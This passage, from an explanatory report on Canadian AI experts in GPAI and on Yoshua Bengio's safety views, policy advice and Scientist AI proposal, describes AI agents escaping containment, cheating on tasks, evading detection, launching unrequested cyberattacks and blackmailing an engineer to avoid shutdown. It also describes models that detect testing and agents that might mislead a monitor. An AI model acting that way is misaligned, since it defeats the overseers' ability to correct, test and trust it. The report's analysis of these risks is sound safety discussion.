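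The database is more original. It links each risk to the available safeguards and the organisations working on them (Hodes and Corruble, 2025, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*). It covers deliberate misuse, unintended harm to society, and systems that escape human control. An official can look up automated hacking, for instance, and see which defences exist and where there are gaps. A school of government in Dubai and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped pay for it. The Dubai school has since expanded the work under the name GRASP, according to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*.

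SAFE therefore did the mapping and presented it in Paris in February 2025, but it did little to establish which safeguards work. None of the three Canadians on GPAI's 2023 roster wrote either report. Canada's experts had led much of GPAI's early work on responsible AI, but they had little part in its main project on the safety of advanced AI.

### GPAI in 2026

The partnership's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs (GPAI, 2026). GPAI still has 44 member countries, and its expert community has more than 240 people, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. That is more than the 150 in the old experts group but well below the 400 whom SAFE invited in 2024, so either the community has shrunk or the OECD now counts it differently.

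CEIMIA, Inria and NICT run the practical work, now called GPAI Associated Projects. The 2026 plan has nine, including the scaling project that began under Régis and Chatila, a guide to sharing government data, a network of laboratories that study AI at work, and a student programme in which CEIMIA runs simulations. Two projects are new this year. One will build datasets and models for more of the world's languages and cultures, and the other will set up an online library of good practice. The OECD describes seven of the nine, and none of the seven is mainly about the dangers of advanced AI.

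It is unclear who now serves as an expert for Canada. The November 2023 roster predates the merger, and even the term of Shee, the newest of the three Canadians on it, would have ended in 2026. CEIMIA counted 14 Canadians, half of them from Quebec, who had been GPAI experts by March 2024. The rosters also list 14 if observers are included, but CEIMIA did not publish names with its figure.

Ottawa's support for CEIMIA is also uncertain. The original five-year federal commitment would have run out in about 2025, and the centre made finding other funding a priority in 2024. The OECD reports that all three centres receive "national funding and support", so the federal government is probably still contributing to CEIMIA. But the OECD gives no amount, and some of the money may come from Quebec.

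## What the Canadian experts have said about the risks of AI

### Risk in GPAI's early reports

In its first report, published in November 2020, the Responsible AI group was mainly worried about people using AI badly. Bengio and Chatila wrote that AI could hurt individuals and communities if people developed or used it in "careless or devious ways". GPAI gave misinformation as an example of a global problem that AI makes worse. It also expected the benefits to be uneven, because only rich countries or schools might be able to use the best tools. It also warned that badly designed systems could shut out vulnerable people or reinforce prejudice. A year later, GPAI raised concerns about extremism and harassment on social media, and about AI's carbon footprint.

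Neither report mentions people losing control of AI systems. The closest is a line in the 2020 report that lists safety among the qualities an audit could check. The idea was already public, as Stuart Russell, an observer in the group in both years, had published a book about it in 2019. But the omission doesn't show what any one member thought, because these were group documents with a mandate tied to the UN's development goals, and Bengio and Chatila credited the 2020 report to all 30 members.

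### Bengio's change of view

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio wrote that in those years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to building powerful systems that nobody knows how to control.

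That is a recollection, written to persuade other researchers to change course too. Bengio's 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* is better evidence of what he thought at the time, and it fits the later account. He wrote that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade, but that the harms he had discussed in the past included discrimination and the concentration of expertise, money and power in a few hands. He added that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

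Bengio has kept some of the older concerns. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he named three global threats: misuse by groups such as terrorists, concentration of power, and loss of control.

Bengio's estimates of when AI will match people have changed. On 5 February 2024 he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but that superhuman AI might now arrive within 20 years, or even a few. By March 2026, according to the same committee's *Evidence* (2026), he thought the trend on many tests of reasoning and planning pointed to AI reaching human level in about five years. He said expert estimates ranged from two to 20 years.

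### Why he expects AI to escape control

Bengio explained his reasoning in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026. In the preceding months, AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

His explanation starts with training, in which a model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it by trial and error, adjusting it to make the behaviour they reward more likely. They reward it for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools, and giving answers that human raters approve of.

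A trained AI system behaves as if it had goals, but nobody has written down exactly what those goals are. Developers may want honest answers, for example, but if they reward whatever raters like, they will often reward flattery. A system that learns by imitating human text also picks up other goals, because the people who wrote the text were pursuing goals of their own. Researchers call the gap between what people want and what the system does misalignment.

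Self-preservation can follow from almost any goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a project by Friday, and the agent discovers that a newer model will replace it on Wednesday. It can't finish the project if it is switched off, so preventing the replacement would help it reach its goal, even though nobody told it to survive. Gaining information and control over its surroundings is useful for the same reason. Bengio also expects agents with overlapping goals to work together.

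More capable systems are better at finding ways to reach a goal, including ways their developers did not foresee. They may also be harder to test. Bengio told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on 12 March 2026 that the most advanced models appeared to detect when they were being tested and acted to pass. In that case, testers can learn little from a good result about what the model will do in ordinary use.

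Bengio thinks AI companies are less careful about safety because they believe they are in a winner-take-all race.

Bengio calls his explanations of the incidents hypotheses, and says he uses words like "seek" as shorthand, without implying anything about consciousness. The evidence is better for some steps of his argument than for others. Companies and academics have reported deception and self-preservation in experiments, including one in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The incidents of 2026 were more serious because the agents got out and attacked other systems. But the incidents do not show that an AI could keep power against determined human opposition. Bengio argues that this depends on how much more capable the systems become and how much access people give them.

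### Objections and replies

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio answered many objections, including that human-level AI is impossible or far away, that a very intelligent system would naturally be kind, and that existing laws are enough. He also responded to the charge that the argument for AI safety uses a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to justify almost anything. Bengio had often debated the subject with his friend Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who sees some of these issues very differently.

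Rapid progress has weakened the claim that human-level AI is far away. Bengio told MPs about a poll in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The poll measures opinion rather than risk, but if those researchers are even roughly right, it is hard to argue that the chance is tiny.

It is harder to show that intelligence leads to control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* looks for gaps in the general argument, one step of which is that far greater intelligence would give AI systems more power and resources than people. Bengio relies on this step when he says that "intelligence gives power". But even a brilliant system needs access to computers, money or people who will do what it asks. Companies are already granting that access, which partly answers this objection. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry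 and Technology*, Bengio says that companies are making their systems more autonomous, with less human oversight, because automating more jobs requires it.

Critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI does now. Bengio connects the two through misalignment. He thinks the training that produces a flattering chatbot, which may encourage a vulnerable user's delusions, could also produce an agent that resists shutdown. This is a good reply for chatbots, but it is less convincing for something like a biased hiring program, which can treat people unfairly without having anything like a goal.

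The most politically powerful objection to slowing down is that a country that does so will lose to its rivals. Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices" and that everyone loses it, since no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. But a country that stops alone may still fall behind without making anyone safer. Bengio's own historical example shows the difficulty. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He wants to begin with a small group of democracies that share Canada's concerns, which is more practical than waiting for 190 governments to agree. But an agreement among middle powers would not bind the United States or China, where most of the leading companies are.

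### Scientist AI and LawZero

As a technical remedy, Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but does not act. Unlike an agent, which chooses actions to reach a goal, it would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If it has no goal that a false answer could serve, it has no reason to lie or to keep itself running.

Such a system could also supervise agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a way to watch, judge and block other AI models. Suppose a company blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent asks to delete the company's old backup files. The Scientist AI estimates the chance of serious harm at one in 100, so the software refuses the request.

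This only works if the estimates are accurate, including in situations unlike anything in the training data. The agent might mislead the supervisor about what an action will do. An overcautious supervisor would block so much useful work that companies would be tempted to turn it off. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer.

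*ASI existential risk* objects more broadly that much of the work on making AI follow human intentions speeds up dangerous capabilities and leaves the world just as vulnerable to dangerous technologies. An honest system that is excellent at chemistry could still help someone make a weapon. Bengio partly agrees. He told senators that even if AI behaved reliably, people could use it to secure their own power, so he wants laws and treaties as well as better technology.

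He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. LawZero started in Montréal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 it had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for its approach. LawZero was still building the system in November.

LawZero has had far more success with governments than Bengio's drug discovery project did. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) put LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany at C$300 million. Bengio's figure, "more than $200 million", is about the same if he meant US dollars. The C$300 million is about 20 times the most that Canada and Quebec originally promised GPAI and its Montréal centre.

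### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back the report. Bengio told senators that its purpose is to establish a shared scientific understanding.

The panel has had to account for disagreements among experts, including about jobs. Bengio told MPs that economists who expect AI's capabilities to level off soon predict a small effect on jobs, because the effect so far has been small, while those who expect progress to continue predict a large effect that comes too fast for society to adapt. This is useful to a government, which can watch whether AI's capabilities keep improving.

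Speaking for himself, Bengio advised preparing for the possibility that AI will replace a very large share of jobs within five years. He warned that the countries where companies train their models might tax the profits, leaving Canada to support the people who had lost their jobs.

The safety report is closer to the climate-style panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018 than GPAI's projects were, because it assesses evidence. But it covers only general-purpose AI, not AI as a whole. Since early 2026, Bengio has also co-chaired a similar body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

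### Bengio's advice to Ottawa

In February 2025 the federal government set up a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group with Bengio as chair. The Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists nine other members. The group advises the industry minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on new risks, research priorities and regulation, and is supposed to meet every six to eight weeks. The industry department can direct the group's work and must approve its reports before publication. Bengio also chairs the working group on responsible and safe AI within the government's main AI advisory council, according to the Government of Canada's *Member biographies*. He used to co-chair the whole council, which two technology executives now co-chair.

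In February 2024, Bengio testified to MPs studying Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He told them to pass it quickly, because an imperfect law that they could adapt later was better than none. He expected enforcement to be about two years away, so he wanted some rules to apply at once. Under these rules, companies would have to register systems above a certain level of capability and tell the government about their safety measures and tests. He also wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they finished training it. He said the list of high-impact systems should cover threats such as models that help people design weapons or that copy themselves against instructions.

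The bill did not become law. When Bengio returned to the committee on 23 March 2026, he asked for simpler rules that would require companies to be open about how they manage risk and to show that their systems will not cause harm that scientists can anticipate. He said that California, New York and the EU already had similar laws.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, disagreed with Bengio at the same hearing. Geist thought C-27 had been rushed, that copying the EU could make Canada less competitive, and that Parliament should avoid "panic-driven policies". In reply to a later question, Bengio said that cautious investors and a lack of confidence were holding Europe back, rather than its AI law, and that all but one of the American companies had accepted the EU's requirements. That shows large companies can operate under the rules, but a small Canadian firm might find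 them more of a burden. Both professors wanted more openness, and Geist wanted a separate AI transparency act.

The committee held its last meeting on the subject on 16 June 2026 and expected to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026).

Bengio's public warnings became more urgent after the summer's incidents. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and he compared the guardrails it needed to nuclear arms controls. On 23 September he spoke at the UN Security Council meeting where executives from three leading AI companies also briefed the council, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He called for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. He had already raised licensing in 2024, when he told MPs that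 a registry would help a regulator set the terms for future permits.

In October, Bengio asked employees of the leading AI companies to leave if they truly put safety first. He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. If the most cautious people left, the companies would also have fewer employees arguing for caution. Bengio answered that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of releasing the next model. He gave the same warning in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

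### Régis on rights and Piovesan on audits

Régis, who succeeded Bengio as co-chair of GPAI's Responsible AI group, testified at the same hearing as him in February 2024. She told MPs that she had co-chaired the group from 2 January 2022 to December 2023.

Régis agreed that Canada urgently needed a binding law, and said she had thought so for five years. But she was more concerned with who would enforce it and whom it would protect. Under the bill, the AI commissioner would have been closely tied to the industry department, which also funds AI. She wanted a fully independent office that could take complaints directly from the public, fine companies and order them to fix problems. She also wanted companies to assess how high-impact systems affect human rights, and to publish part of the results.

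Régis also thought a national law would give Canada international influence. Other countries' decisions about AI would affect Canada anyway, and she thought Canada would be more credible in international discussions if it had clear standards of its own.

Her proposals and Bengio's are compatible but would catch different problems. A test of the kind Bengio wants might show that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, but an employer could still use that model to screen job applicants and reject qualified people from one ethnic group. A human rights assessment could catch this only once someone knew how the employer planned to use the model. Bengio's checks have to come earlier because some of the dangers he has in mind could appear during training.

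Piovesan's position in 2026 was closer to Bengio's. According to the House committee's *Evidence* for 7 May, she asked that companies be transparent about how they manage risk and show that their systems "will minimize harm". Bengio had made nearly the same request six weeks earlier. She also wanted international treaties, a stronger AI Safety Institute and a new privacy law, since the current one predates the smartphone.

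Piovesan's most distinctive proposal was a Canadian market in AI assurance. Accredited auditors and laboratories would check systems used for important purposes, both before and after release. Government buyers would ask for the results, and insurers would consider certification when setting their terms. She said rules would be "largely symbolic" without independent checks, and she thought the market would make AI safer and create business for Canadian firms.

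Auditing would work best for systems that behave the same way in a test as they do in use. If Bengio is right that the most advanced models can detect when they are being tested, an auditor could certify one that is unsafe. Piovesan's plan partly allows for this, because she wanted auditors to check systems in real use as well as in the laboratory. But checks in real use come after release, and Bengio wants proof of safety before then.
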